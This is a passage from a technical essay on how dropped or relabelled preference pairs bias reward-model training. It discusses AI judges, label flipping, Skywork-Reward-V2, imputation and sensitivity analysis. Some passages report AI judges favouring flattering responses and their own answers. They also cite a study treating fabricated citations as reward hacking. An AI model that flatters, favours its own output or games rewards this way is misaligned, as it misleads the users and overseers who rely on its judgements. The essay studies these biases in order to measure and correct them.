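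AI judges chose the flattering response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and people about half the time. If all the dropped pairs offered this choice and made up 30 per cent of the data, replacing their labels would raise the overall share of labels favouring flattery by 7.5 to 10.5 points. A strong model preference isn't always an error, though, because people may share it. Models chose the response with lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked the lists too, and reward models conflicted with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs.

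AI judges sometimes favour length less than people do. *DSArena* (2026) compared human and AI preferences on 500 pairs of data analyses produced by AI agents. People chose the report with more pages 68.9 per cent of the time, while the judges did so 57.6 per cent of the time. People also chose the report with more figures more often (69.7 against 56.7 per cent), but the judges chose the analysis that had used more software tools more often than people did. A builder who corrected the judges' labels for an assumed bias towards length would have widened the gap on report length.

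AI and human judges may also apply the same word differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People presumably call a long answer verbose only if it could have been shorter.

Some judges favour their own responses. On the ArenaHard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 per cent below other judges' ratings to 90 per cent above them. A high rating for a model's own answer may be deserved, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted judgement of each response's quality from the judge's score. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that also accounts for differences in judges' strictness. Both methods need an independent judgement of the same responses, just as a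 builder needs human votes on dropped pairs to calculate m − p.

The replacement label can also depend on which judge the builder uses. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, ran 21 judges on 50,013 pairs. On 23 per cent of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that gave a definite verdict chose the less popular response. The judges mostly described the responses the same way but weighted their qualities differently. In one example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 rated one plan as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other as more insightful.

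Combining several judges reduces biases specific to individual judges but not biases they share, which voting can amplify. If five judges each independently favour the longer response with probability 0.7, the majority favours it 84 per cent of the time, and the 6-point error in the first example grows to about 10 points. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in AI responses, a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels less well than one small judge trained on human preferences.

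### When the judge learned from the kept labels

Training a judge on human preferences doesn't help if those preferences have already gone through the filter. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer responses with lists, three people judge each pair, and the builder keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. The filter drops 72 per cent of the pairs. The builder then trains a judge on the kept labels, where lists win 77 per cent of the votes, and uses it to label the dropped pairs, where lists won only 53 per cent.

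| Treatment of the dropped pairs | Overall share for lists |
|---|---|
| Keep the original votes | 60% |
| Delete the pairs | 77% |
| Draw labels from the judge's probabilities | 77% |
| Use the judge's more likely label | 94% |

The random draws reproduce the kept share exactly, so they restore the size of the dataset without correcting the bias. Filling in the more likely label adds the error from hard labels to the error from filtering. If the builder trains the next judge on the completed dataset, that judge starts from 94 per cent.

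Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, the preferred response was the one with jargon in 54.4 per cent of the pairs where only one response used it. Yet reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs that isolated jargon. Across the five features studied, the correlation between a feature and preference was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Further training on examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses reduced the average rate of disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, though disagreements over lists and flattery became slightly more common.

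### New responses change the question

Regenerating the responses discards both the comparison that divided people and their votes on it. The labels on the new pairs contain no information about the formula's p, even if all of them are correct.

Choosing the best and worst of several responses also magnifies the effect of the judge's biases. For example, a judge might score each response as its quality plus half its length, where quality and length are unrelated and both measured in standard deviations. If this judge relabels a random pair, the winner is longer than the loser by 0.5 standard deviations on average. If the builder instead generates eight responses and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, the average difference is 1.3 standard deviations. The judge is equally biased in both cases, but the second dataset teaches a preference for length with much more extreme examples.

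### When does flipping a label help?

Flipping a rejected label is a form of imputation that replaces a recorded value with the model's prediction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried it in early 2024. In their data, the average prediction of ten reward models differed from about a quarter of the training labels. Flipping the labels with the strongest disagreement improved a new reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. But GPT-4 had cleaned the held-out labels, so the result partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

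Flipping improves the labels only if most of the flagged ones are wrong. If 60 per cent are wrong, flipping raises the share of correct labels from 40 to 60 per cent, but it also introduces errors in the 40 per cent that were right, which deletion would have avoided. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared flipping with deletion on four datasets. One of their methods flags a pair if most of six reward models score the rejected response higher. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to language models trained on each version of the data.

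| Dataset | Original labels | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect labels did better than flipping them every time, and on three of the datasets flipping was worse than leaving the labels unchanged. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, which flipping can't repair. Some of the suspect labels were right. In Anthropic-HH, both responses were sometimes harmful, and a single AI judge that had to choose between them kept the original label about half the time. The scores comparing removal and flipping come from a reward model, so they don't show how either affects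 preferences that reward models share but people don't.

### Keeping and flipping in Skywork-Reward-V2

If a builder keeps every label that matches a model's prediction and flips the rest, every label in the finished dataset matches the model's prediction. Flipping also leaves no sign of where people often disagreed with the model, whereas deleting the contrary labels would at least leave fewer labels there.

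Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest test of keeping some preference labels and flipping others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained most of their reward models on the 26 million they kept. For an experimental version of their best model, they added pairs from the other 14 million with the labels flipped, and its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

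The actual pipeline is less circular than simply keeping or flipping labels. In its main automatic step, a label stood if the current reward model agreed with it, and otherwise a panel of AI judges decided. This is equivalent to a majority vote among the original label, the reward model and the panel, so the original label determines the result only when the other two would disagree.

The stricter filter with the "gold" reward model gives the original label even less influence. A pair passed if its label matched the gold model and at least one of the other two. If the builder flips every label that fails, the final label is the gold model's whenever either of the other models agrees with it. When both disagree with the gold model, the original label is always reversed. The paper describes the flipping rule in several ways, and for the training run it mentions only flips that agree with humans,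 which may exclude the cases where both models disagree with the gold model.

Very few of the flipped labels could have been human votes, because all the pairs with original human labels went through the first stage, which handled only about one in forty of the total. Most flips therefore replaced one model's label with another's. The models guiding these flips had learned from human verification, and people also checked many labels in the first stage.

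In random samples, people agreed with 92 per cent of the flipped labels, which supports the flips. The figure was 57 per cent when an older reward model decided what to flip. If the team had flipped all 14 million discarded pairs, and people agreed with 92 per cent of all flipped labels and 86 per cent of all kept ones, the original public labels would have matched people's judgement only about 59 per cent of the time. That is low but plausible, because human agreement with UltraFeedback's labels can be as low.

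The gains depended heavily on human guidance. In a test of one round of the first stage, curation by AI alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. A longer experiment on an early version of the data gave these scores after eight rounds:

| Training data | With human guidance | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered pairs plus flipped ones | 83.0 | 74.5 |

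The original, unfiltered labels scored 72.2. With AI alone, adding flipped pairs lowered the score at seven of the nine checkpoints.

"Human guidance" here includes the annotators' tools as well as their opinions. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those with model-written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. Much of the benefit probably came from checking facts and code. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded a pair if an annotator couldn't determine which response was better, so the human labels that guide the pipeline under-represent the comparisons on which people disagree.

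Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences, that not all discarded pairs are wrong or useless, and that the benefit of relabelling them is "purely empirical". They lacked the budget to examine the flipped pool closely and warn that it may contain preferences that aren't broadly representative.

### Would the benchmarks notice?

The rise from 85.8 to 88.6 is good evidence that the flipped labels helped on the kinds of pairs in the seven benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks contain few contested pairs by design. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness use questions with checkable answers, and RM-Bench introduces errors through small changes to responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the test pairs they read showed "a strong preference signal", though they didn't measure this.

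PPE Preference is the most relevant of the seven benchmarks because it has about 16,000 human choices between chatbot responses. Adding the flipped pairs raised accuracy on it from 77.3 to 79.8 per cent. A model's expected accuracy on individual votes can't exceed the average size of the majority, so the majority must average at least about 80 per cent. Many pairs could still be contested, since a third could divide people evenly if the rest divided them 95 to 5.

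Even then, we would learn little from accuracy about the contested third. When votes on a pair are evenly split, a model is right half the time whichever response it prefers. A reward model that had learned to predict a clear winner on such pairs would therefore have the same accuracy as one that had learned to predict a near tie. A benchmark would need several votes per pair and a score for predicted probabilities to detect the difference.

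AI judges are better replacements where answers can be checked. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared labels from several methods with their verified human labels. AI judges alone agreed with 75 per cent of the verified labels on objective pairs and 63 per cent on subjective ones, while people without AI tools agreed with 81 and 76 per cent. All the project's judges combined beat the best reward model on JudgeBench (87.8 to 83.4) but lost to it on PPE Preference (75.7 to 79.8).

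### Several imputed labels instead of one

A single imputed label looks as certain as a real vote, so an analyst who treats the two alike will overstate the precision of the result. Rubin's solution was multiple imputation. The analyst fills each gap several times with random draws, analyses each completed dataset separately, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

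M is the number of completed datasets. W is the average variance within them, calculated as if every label were real, and B is the variance of the estimates across datasets.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with 300 labels missing, and the missing labels are filled in five times. The longer response is preferred in 58, 60, 61, 59 and 62 per cent of pairs in the five completed versions, an average of 60 per cent. The sampling variance within a version is about 0.6 × 0.4/1,000 = 0.00024, and the variance between the five shares is 0.00025. The total variance is 0.00024 + (1 + 1/5) × 0.00025 = 0.00054, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of 4.6 points. An analyst who used only one version would have left out the variance between versions and reported a margin of about 3.0 points.

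The draws should also reflect uncertainty about the judge's probabilities, for example by refitting the judge to a fresh resample of its training data for each draw. This means training the reward model several times. A single run with the judge's average probabilities as targets gives the same training loss as averaging over many draws, because the Bradley-Terry penalty is linear in the label. The single run takes much less compute but doesn't show how much the results vary.

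Multiple imputation normally assumes that the missing labels are MAR, because the analyst fits the imputation model to the kept labels and applies it to the dropped ones. In the example with lists, the completed datasets would all centre on 77 per cent, and the true figure of 60 per cent could lie well outside the margin of error. An analyst can shift the predictions to allow for labels that are MNAR, but has to get the size of the shift from a source other than the kept labels.

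### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A random follow-up sample of dropped pairs can supply that information. Prediction-powered inference uses it to correct the judge's labels:

estimated share = judge's share in all dropped pairs + (human share − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose a builder has dropped 3,000 pairs, and the judge favours the longer response in 70 per cent of them. In a random sample of 385 of these pairs, the judge favours the longer response in 71 per cent and people favour it in 50 per cent. The estimated share of all 3,000 in which people would favour the longer response is then 70 + (50 − 71), or 49 per cent. A badly biased judge need not bias this estimate, because the sample measures the judge's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older survey-sampling methods, which use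 auxiliary information to improve an estimate from a small sample.

The sample alone would also give an unbiased estimate, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The judge reduces that margin only if it agrees with people often enough. For each sampled pair, the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human label is the rate of disagreement minus (m − p)², compared with 0.25 for a human label that is equally likely to go either way. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 per cent of pairs, always by preferring the longer response, the variance is 0.16 and the margin falls to about 4 points. If it disagrees on 40 per cent, and prefers the longer response in three quarters of those cases, the variance is 0.36 and the margin rises to about 6 points.

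The basic method would therefore be less precise than ignoring the judge if agreement were 63 per cent, the level AI judges reached on Skywork's subjective pairs. Later versions give the judge's labels less weight when they predict poorly. A builder could also improve the judge first. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's assessments of qualities such as clarity and detail, but learned new weights for them from reference labels. This raised average agreement with held-out reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. The builder should learn the weights from one set of human labels and estimate the remaining bias from another.

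The human sample has to come from the dropped pairs. If the builder samples kept pairs instead, and the judge agrees with the human labels on those pairs, the correction is zero and the 6-point error in the first example remains.

Xia and colleagues extend the method from estimating a share to training a language model. Their debiased DPO starts with the usual penalty on the AI labels, then adds a correction from the pairs that have both AI and human labels. The correction is the average of the human-label penalty minus the AI-label penalty. If D = 1, the judge prefers response 1 and the annotator prefers response 2, the penalty is 0.31 under the judge's label and 1.31 under the annotator's. The pair therefore contributes 1.00 to the average, which training can reduce by lowering D. Pairs on which the judge and the annotator agree contribute zero.

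For a contested label the correction always equals D, so it pushes the score down equally hard however low the score already is. A flexible model that memorised the few human-labelled pairs could therefore drive the score down without limit. The paper's guarantee for debiased DPO assumes bounded scores.

If a different model wrote the responses in the human-labelled pairs, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be more likely to write. This weighting corrects for differences between the models' responses, but it can't correct for human labels that are missing because of how people voted.

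Xia and colleagues tested two versions of their approach on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using judges they had deliberately biased towards the first response, longer summaries or text resembling the judge's own. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63 to 67 per cent of the time. Both versions did better than simply mixing the two kinds of label, and came close to models trained entirely on target labels. But the target labels also came from models, a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the summaries and dialogue. The experiments show that a modest sample of target labels can correct one model's labels towards another's. Human annotators disagree with one another, so correcting towards their preferences may need a larger sample.

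## How much could the dropped comparisons change the result?

An analyst can't tell from the kept labels whether dropping depended on preference, and may have no way to send the dropped pairs back to people. The analyst can still work out how much the result would change under different assumptions about the missing labels. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Molenberghs (2009), in *Incomplete Data in Clinical Studies*, defines it broadly as any way of assessing how conclusions change when an analyst varies assumptions that are often untestable.

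Suppose a builder collects 10,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and keeps 7,000 of them. The longer response wins 60 per cent of the kept pairs. Would the longer response also have won most of all 10,000 pairs?

### The worst cases

The economist Charles Manski starts with no assumption at all about the missing data. As Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, sets out, the overall share is a weighted average of the kept and dropped shares:

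overall share = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × q

Here q is the share of dropped pairs that the longer response would have won. The data supply every number except q, which must lie between 0 and 1, so the overall share is between 42 and 72 per cent. Manski calls this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30 per cent of the pairs are missing. Sampling error adds about one percentage point at each end.

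*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives a formula for graded answers, in which the width of the range of possible averages is the missing share times the length of the scale. The HelpSteer scale runs from −3 to 3, so if 30 per cent of the grades are missing, the average could lie anywhere in a range 1.8 points wide.

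A builder who assigns filters at random can narrow the range without guessing q. Suppose a random half of the pairs go through a different filter, which also keeps 70 per cent, and the longer response is recorded as the winner in 36 per cent of all the pairs in that half. The range for that half is then 36 to 66 per cent. Apart from chance, the true share is the same in both halves, so it must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 42 and 66 per cent.

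### Shifting the odds among the dropped pairs

Few people would believe that the shorter response won every dropped pair. A pattern-mixture model lets the analyst try milder assumptions:

log-odds among dropped pairs = log-odds among kept pairs + δ

δ (delta) is a sensitivity parameter. The analyst cannot estimate it from the data, so they vary it to see how the result changes. The longer response wins 60 per cent of the kept pairs, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. With δ = −1, the log-odds among the dropped pairs are 1 lower, at −0.59, so the longer response wins 36 per cent of the dropped pairs and 53 per cent of the full set.

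| δ | Longer response's share of dropped pairs | Its share of all pairs | Labels for the longer response that were dropped | Labels for the shorter response that were dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 80% | 66% | 36% | 17% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| −0.41 | 50% | 57% | 26% | 35% |
| −1 | 36% | 53% | 20% | 41% |
| −1.42 | 27% | 50% | 16% | 44% |
| −2 | 17% | 47% | 11% | 47% |

The tipping point is where 0.42 + 0.3q = 0.5, which gives q = 0.08/0.3, or about 27 per cent. The log-odds at that value of q are −1.01, which is 1.42 below those of the kept pairs, so the longer response loses its majority only if δ is below about −1.42.

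The records may explain some of the difference between kept and dropped pairs. *Nonignorable missing data*, a textbook section, advises analysts to predict the missing values from everything recorded and to use δ only for the difference the records don't explain. Suppose the dropped pairs include more poetry, and longer responses win less often in poetry among the kept pairs. If adjusting for topic alone lowers the longer response's predicted win rate in the dropped pairs to 55 per cent, δ would have to be −1.21 to reverse the majority.

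### Fixing how dropping depends on the vote

The last two columns of the table describe the same scenarios as a selection model. Let Y be 1 if the label favours the longer response and 0 if it favours the shorter one, and assume

log-odds of being dropped = a + τY

Molenberghs describes a method that fixes τ (tau) at a chosen value, estimates everything else, and repeats the fit at other values. If τ = 0, the labels are missing at random (MAR). If τ = −1, only one combination of a and the overall share reproduces the recorded counts. In that combination, the longer response gets 53 per cent of all the labels, and the filter dropped 20 per cent of the labels in its favour and 41 per cent of the rest.

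This is the same answer as for δ = −1. For a two-way label on one kind of pair, τ and δ are always equal, because the odds ratio between two yes-or-no variables is the same whichever one the analyst treats as the outcome. The model used for the Vienna surveys is also the same, with β equal to half of τ, except that the analyst tries to estimate β instead of fixing it.

Leurent, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, prefer pattern-mixture models because people find it easier to judge how missing values differ from recorded ones than to judge a log-odds ratio. With preference labels, an analyst can report both how the dropped labels differ from the recorded ones and how often each kind of label was dropped. Someone who has read a few dropped pairs can judge whether the longer response would have won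 only 27 per cent of all the dropped pairs, while someone who knows the pipeline may find it easier to judge whether it lost 44 per cent of one kind of label and 16 per cent of the other.

### What the filter rules out

Knowing how the builder filtered the pairs can narrow the range considerably. Suppose three annotators judged each pair and the builder kept only the unanimous ones. Every dropped pair then split two to one, so the longer response received between a third and two thirds of the votes on those pairs. Its share of all votes lies between 52 and 62 per cent, a majority however the dropped votes split. With four annotators, the dropped pairs could include three-to-one splits, and the range widens to between 49.5 and 64.5 per cent.

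The answer is probably near the middle of these ranges. People disagreed about the dropped pairs, so their votes probably split almost evenly between longer and shorter responses. An even split gives an overall share of 57 per cent, and splits from 40–60 to 60–40 give 54 to 60 per cent.

Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, give some support for this. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that a typical pair of models had ties in 11.4 per cent of votes. For pairs whose other votes were within 10 points of an even split, the figure was 21.1 per cent. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of votes from close contests.

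The even-split assumption doesn't apply to a model-agreement filter. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model whose developers collected about 109,000 preference pairs and kept only those where a large language model's predicted preference matched the original label. In a filter like this, every dropped label contradicts the prediction. If the filtering model predicted that the longer response would win 80 per cent of the dropped pairs, the original labels favoured it in only 20 per cent, and its overall share would be 48 per cent instead of 57. Anyone who has the pairs and the filtering model can calculate q instead of running a sensitivity analysis.

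Skips are harder to estimate, since no rule governs them. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) gives some idea of how common they are. Ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product and could decline to answer. They answered 97.2 per cent of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a model to classify, and 82.7 per cent on the hardest tenth. If preference annotators skipped 17.3 per cent of all pairs, the skip rate on that hardest tenth, the worst-case share for the longer response would be 0.827 × 60, or 49.6 per cent, so skipping could only just reverse the majority. But complaints have a correct category, and annotators may skip more often when they are asked for a preference.

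### Choosing the range in advance

Clinical trials have faced this problem for decades, because patients who leave a trial may be doing worse than those who stay. A 2010 report by the US National Research Council, quoted in *Nonignorable missing data*, recommended making sensitivity analysis a mandatory part of reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration expects trial sponsors to plan it, base it on clinically plausible assumptions, and discuss it with the agency before settling on an analysis. It also recommends planning how to record why data are missing, because the reasons help determine which assumptions are plausible.

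Some trials also decide in advance what would count as failure. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, written for a study of aphasia treatments, says the team will call the result equivocal if plausible values of δ can overturn it. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which covers patients' reports of their own health, recommends judging the tipping point against the smallest difference that matters to patients. A developer could similarly decide that a drop from 60 to 57 per cent is too small to matter, but anything below 52 per cent should change how the reward model treats length.

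Analysts can find plausible values of δ by asking experts or by translating δ into rates of loss. *Nonignorable missing data* gives an example in which the chance of recording a patient's blood pressure rises from 65 per cent at a reading of 100 to certainty at 200. Even in this extreme scenario, the missing readings average only 13 points below the recorded ones, so it rules out a δ of −20 as too extreme. Likewise, a builder who doubts that any filter could drop 47 per cent of labels favouring shorter responses and only 11 per cent of the others has a reason to exclude δ = −2.

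The range should also allow for differences between groups. Leurent and colleagues reanalysed a weight-loss trial in which only 31 per cent of the 537 participants had complete data. If the data were MAR, the programme had a 48 per cent chance of being cost-effective. Lowering the missing quality-of-life scores by 10 per cent in both groups lowered that chance only to 41 per cent. Lowering them by 5 per cent in the treatment group alone reduced it to 19 per cent, and doing so in the control group alone raised it to 75 per cent.

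For this reason, *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses for the evoke and evoke+ trials, used to find combinations of departures from the main assumptions that would change the conclusion. A similar problem arises if longer answers seem to win more often in science than in poetry. Applying the same δ to the dropped comparisons in both subjects may hardly change that gap, but using a different δ for each could remove it.

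AI researchers can also commit in advance to how they will treat missing data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a preregistered study whose main analysis left out answers that cited only unverifiable sources. A sensitivity analysis counted those citations as fabricated instead, which increased the number of answers from 42,845 to 43,200. Before running the confirmatory fit, the team recorded that it would give this analysis the same status as the main one. The conclusion stayed the same, as one would expect when fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were missing.

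### Retraining the reward model

Worst-case bounds are impractical to compute for a reward model because it has too many parameters. In principle, an analyst could refit the model for every possible way of filling in the missing labels and report the full range of results. But 3,000 missing two-way labels can be filled in 2³⁰⁰⁰ ways, and Manski notes that the computation can be a considerable challenge even for linear regression. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) proposes representing each missing value or label as an interval to approximate all the possible training sets together. For a reward model built from a large language model, retraining under a few chosen assumptions is more realistic.

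The developer first trains on the kept pairs and uses the resulting model to predict each dropped label. The developer then shifts every prediction by δ and retrains on all 10,000 pairs, with the shifted probabilities as targets. If the first model gives the longer response a 70 per cent chance of winning a dropped pair, then δ = −1 lowers the target to 46 per cent. Setting δ = 0 is a useful test of the code. The targets for the dropped pairs are then the first model's own predictions, so the new model should match the first, apart from random variation in training.

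The adjustment should suit the filter. A shift tied to length makes sense if annotators who prefer short answers skip more often. For an agreement filter, multiplying the predicted log-odds by a number between 0 and 1 would be better, since this moves every dropped pair towards an even split. For a model-agreement filter, the adjustment should move dropped pairs towards the opposite of the filtering model's prediction.

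If a release lacks the dropped pairs, users can apply the selection model instead. They can assume a value for log(k1/k2), the shift that dropping causes in the log-odds, and include it in the training formula so that training doesn't attribute the shift to the scores. At the tipping point, the filter keeps 84 per cent of labels that favour longer responses and 56 per cent of those that favour shorter ones. The shift is then log(0.84/0.56), or 0.41, which accounts for the entire apparent preference for length.

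Small changes in the scores can have large effects on the language model. The table below assumes that only length matters, that the starting model is equally likely to give either response, and that the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example.

| Assumed δ | Longer response's share of all pairs | Its advantage in score | How often the trained model chooses it |
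|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| −0.41 | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |
| −1 | 53% | 0.11 | 74% |
| −1.42 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 47% | −0.12 | 24% |

Changing δ from 0 to −1 still ranks the longer response first, but the trained model gives the shorter answer about 26 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Developers therefore need to compare the resulting language models as well as the reward models' rankings and scores. They should compare the differences in score between two responses, because individual scores have no meaning on their own.

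Each assumption also needs several training runs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Suppose two runs with the same δ disagree about the winner on 8 per cent of test pairs. The assumption hardly matters if two runs with different values of δ disagree on 9 per cent, but it matters a lot if they disagree on 25 per cent.

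The test should concentrate on contested prompts, such as those where annotators' votes split, because all the models will probably agree on the easy ones. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) studies the models that could result from slightly different versions of a training set, and notes that they may make conflicting predictions in individual cases. For each contested prompt, a developer could report whether the same response wins under every assumption in the planned range. Prompts whose winner changes would be good ones to send to several new annotators.

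### Has anyone done this for preference data?

No published study appears to have done such an analysis on a preference dataset, using bounds or a planned range of δ and retraining a reward model under each assumption. The closest is an appendix to Lee's study of how many votes are needed to tell two language models apart. The main analysis drops ties, but the appendix also counts each tie as half a vote for each model and, separately, as a vote against the model listed first.

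| Treatment of ties | Margin over an even split, 10th percentile of model pairs | Votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a vote each | 10.5 points | 300 |
| Counted against the first model | 9.3 points | 385 |

The number of votes needed more than doubles, so dropping ties makes close contests look much easier to settle. The last row isn't a true worst case, because counting ties against the model listed first widens the margin if that model is the weaker one. The analysis also covers only ties, and it ranks language models instead of training a reward model.

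Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examine how many recorded votes an analyst would have to remove to change a ranking in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They estimate each vote's influence, remove the most influential votes and fit the ranking again. On Chatbot Arena, removing a carefully chosen 0.003 per cent of votes, which would be one or two in a set of 50,000, changed the top model. We can't infer from this how the missing votes would have gone, but a lead that depends on so few votes would be unlikely to survive worst-case assumptions about even a small share of missing ones.

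*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), a paper on ranking models, assumes that labels are missing at random (MAR) and warns that if this fails, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information. Missing records are probably part of the reason this difficulty remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often lack detailed logs of how tasks were assigned. Calculating even the worst-case range requires at least a count of the dropped pairs.

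### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The range of 42 to 72 per cent includes 50, so it doesn't settle whether people prefer longer responses. But at least 28 per cent of the labels in the full set favour the shorter response, however the missing pairs were labelled. Manski argues that such bounds give researchers with different beliefs a "domain of consensus", and that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusions less credible.

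Bounds are also narrow when little is missing. If the longer response wins 60 per cent of the kept pairs, and less than a sixth of all pairs are missing, it would still win a majority overall even if it lost every missing pair. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well language models predict individual people's answers, gave every missing prediction its best and worst possible score. After allowing for sampling error, 102 of 270 comparisons still showed a clear difference, compared with 117 in the main analysis.

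Extra information can help when more data is missing. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong use a language model's reading of customer-service conversations to narrow the range for missing satisfaction ratings. The reading need not be accurate, but they assume that, among conversations with the same true rating, it is unrelated to whether the rating is missing. In tests on real conversations with partly simulated data, their ranges were about 89 per cent narrower than the worst-case ranges.

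With two-way labels, this assumption can produce a single answer. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 80 per cent of the kept pairs where people preferred it, and in 40 per cent of those where people preferred the shorter one. Let q be the share of dropped pairs where people preferred the longer response. If the same rates hold in the dropped pairs and the judge picks the longer response in 56 per cent of them, then 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.56, so q is 40 per cent and the share across all pairs is 54 per cent.

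The assumption is doubtful for preference filters. It fails for a model-agreement filter if the filtering model also supplies the extra information, because that model's predictions determine which labels are dropped. It may also fail for an agreement filter, since judges tend to match human labels less well on close pairs. If the judge's two rates were 70 and 50 per cent among the dropped pairs, q would be 30 per cent instead of 40. The method seems better suited to cases where chatbot users choose whether to rate an answer.

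The objection is much stronger for reward models. If every missing label could go either way, the range of possible scores on contested prompts would usually be too wide to guide training, so developers have to rely on scenarios they choose for how the missing labels would have turned out.

### Can analysts choose a range that suits them?

In the example, an analyst who wants the majority to hold can stop at δ = −1, and one who wants to cast doubt on it can continue to −2. Reporting the tipping point makes it harder to choose a range that gives the desired result, because readers can judge whether −1.42 is plausible. But the analyst still chooses which feature the shift follows, and a result that holds under every shift tied to length might not hold under one tied to jargon.

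*Nonignorable missing data* warns against running sensitivity analyses for their own sake. For example, assuming that every patient who left a trial died could overturn almost any result, even though the assumption is implausible. When analysts have no firm idea which scenarios are reasonable, the text recommends a carefully built imputation model over a poorly built sensitivity analysis. This is a fair criticism of an arbitrary range of δ, but builders who wrote the filter usually know something about what it removed.

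Developers have no regulator to agree a plan with, but they can publish the features, the range and the decision rule before retraining, and ask people with no stake in the result to set the range. Relabelling a small random sample of the dropped pairs would leave less room for choice in setting it. If careful relabellers preferred the longer response in about half of 385 such pairs, the margin of error would limit q to between 45 and 55 per cent, and the overall share to between 55.5 and 58.5 per cent.
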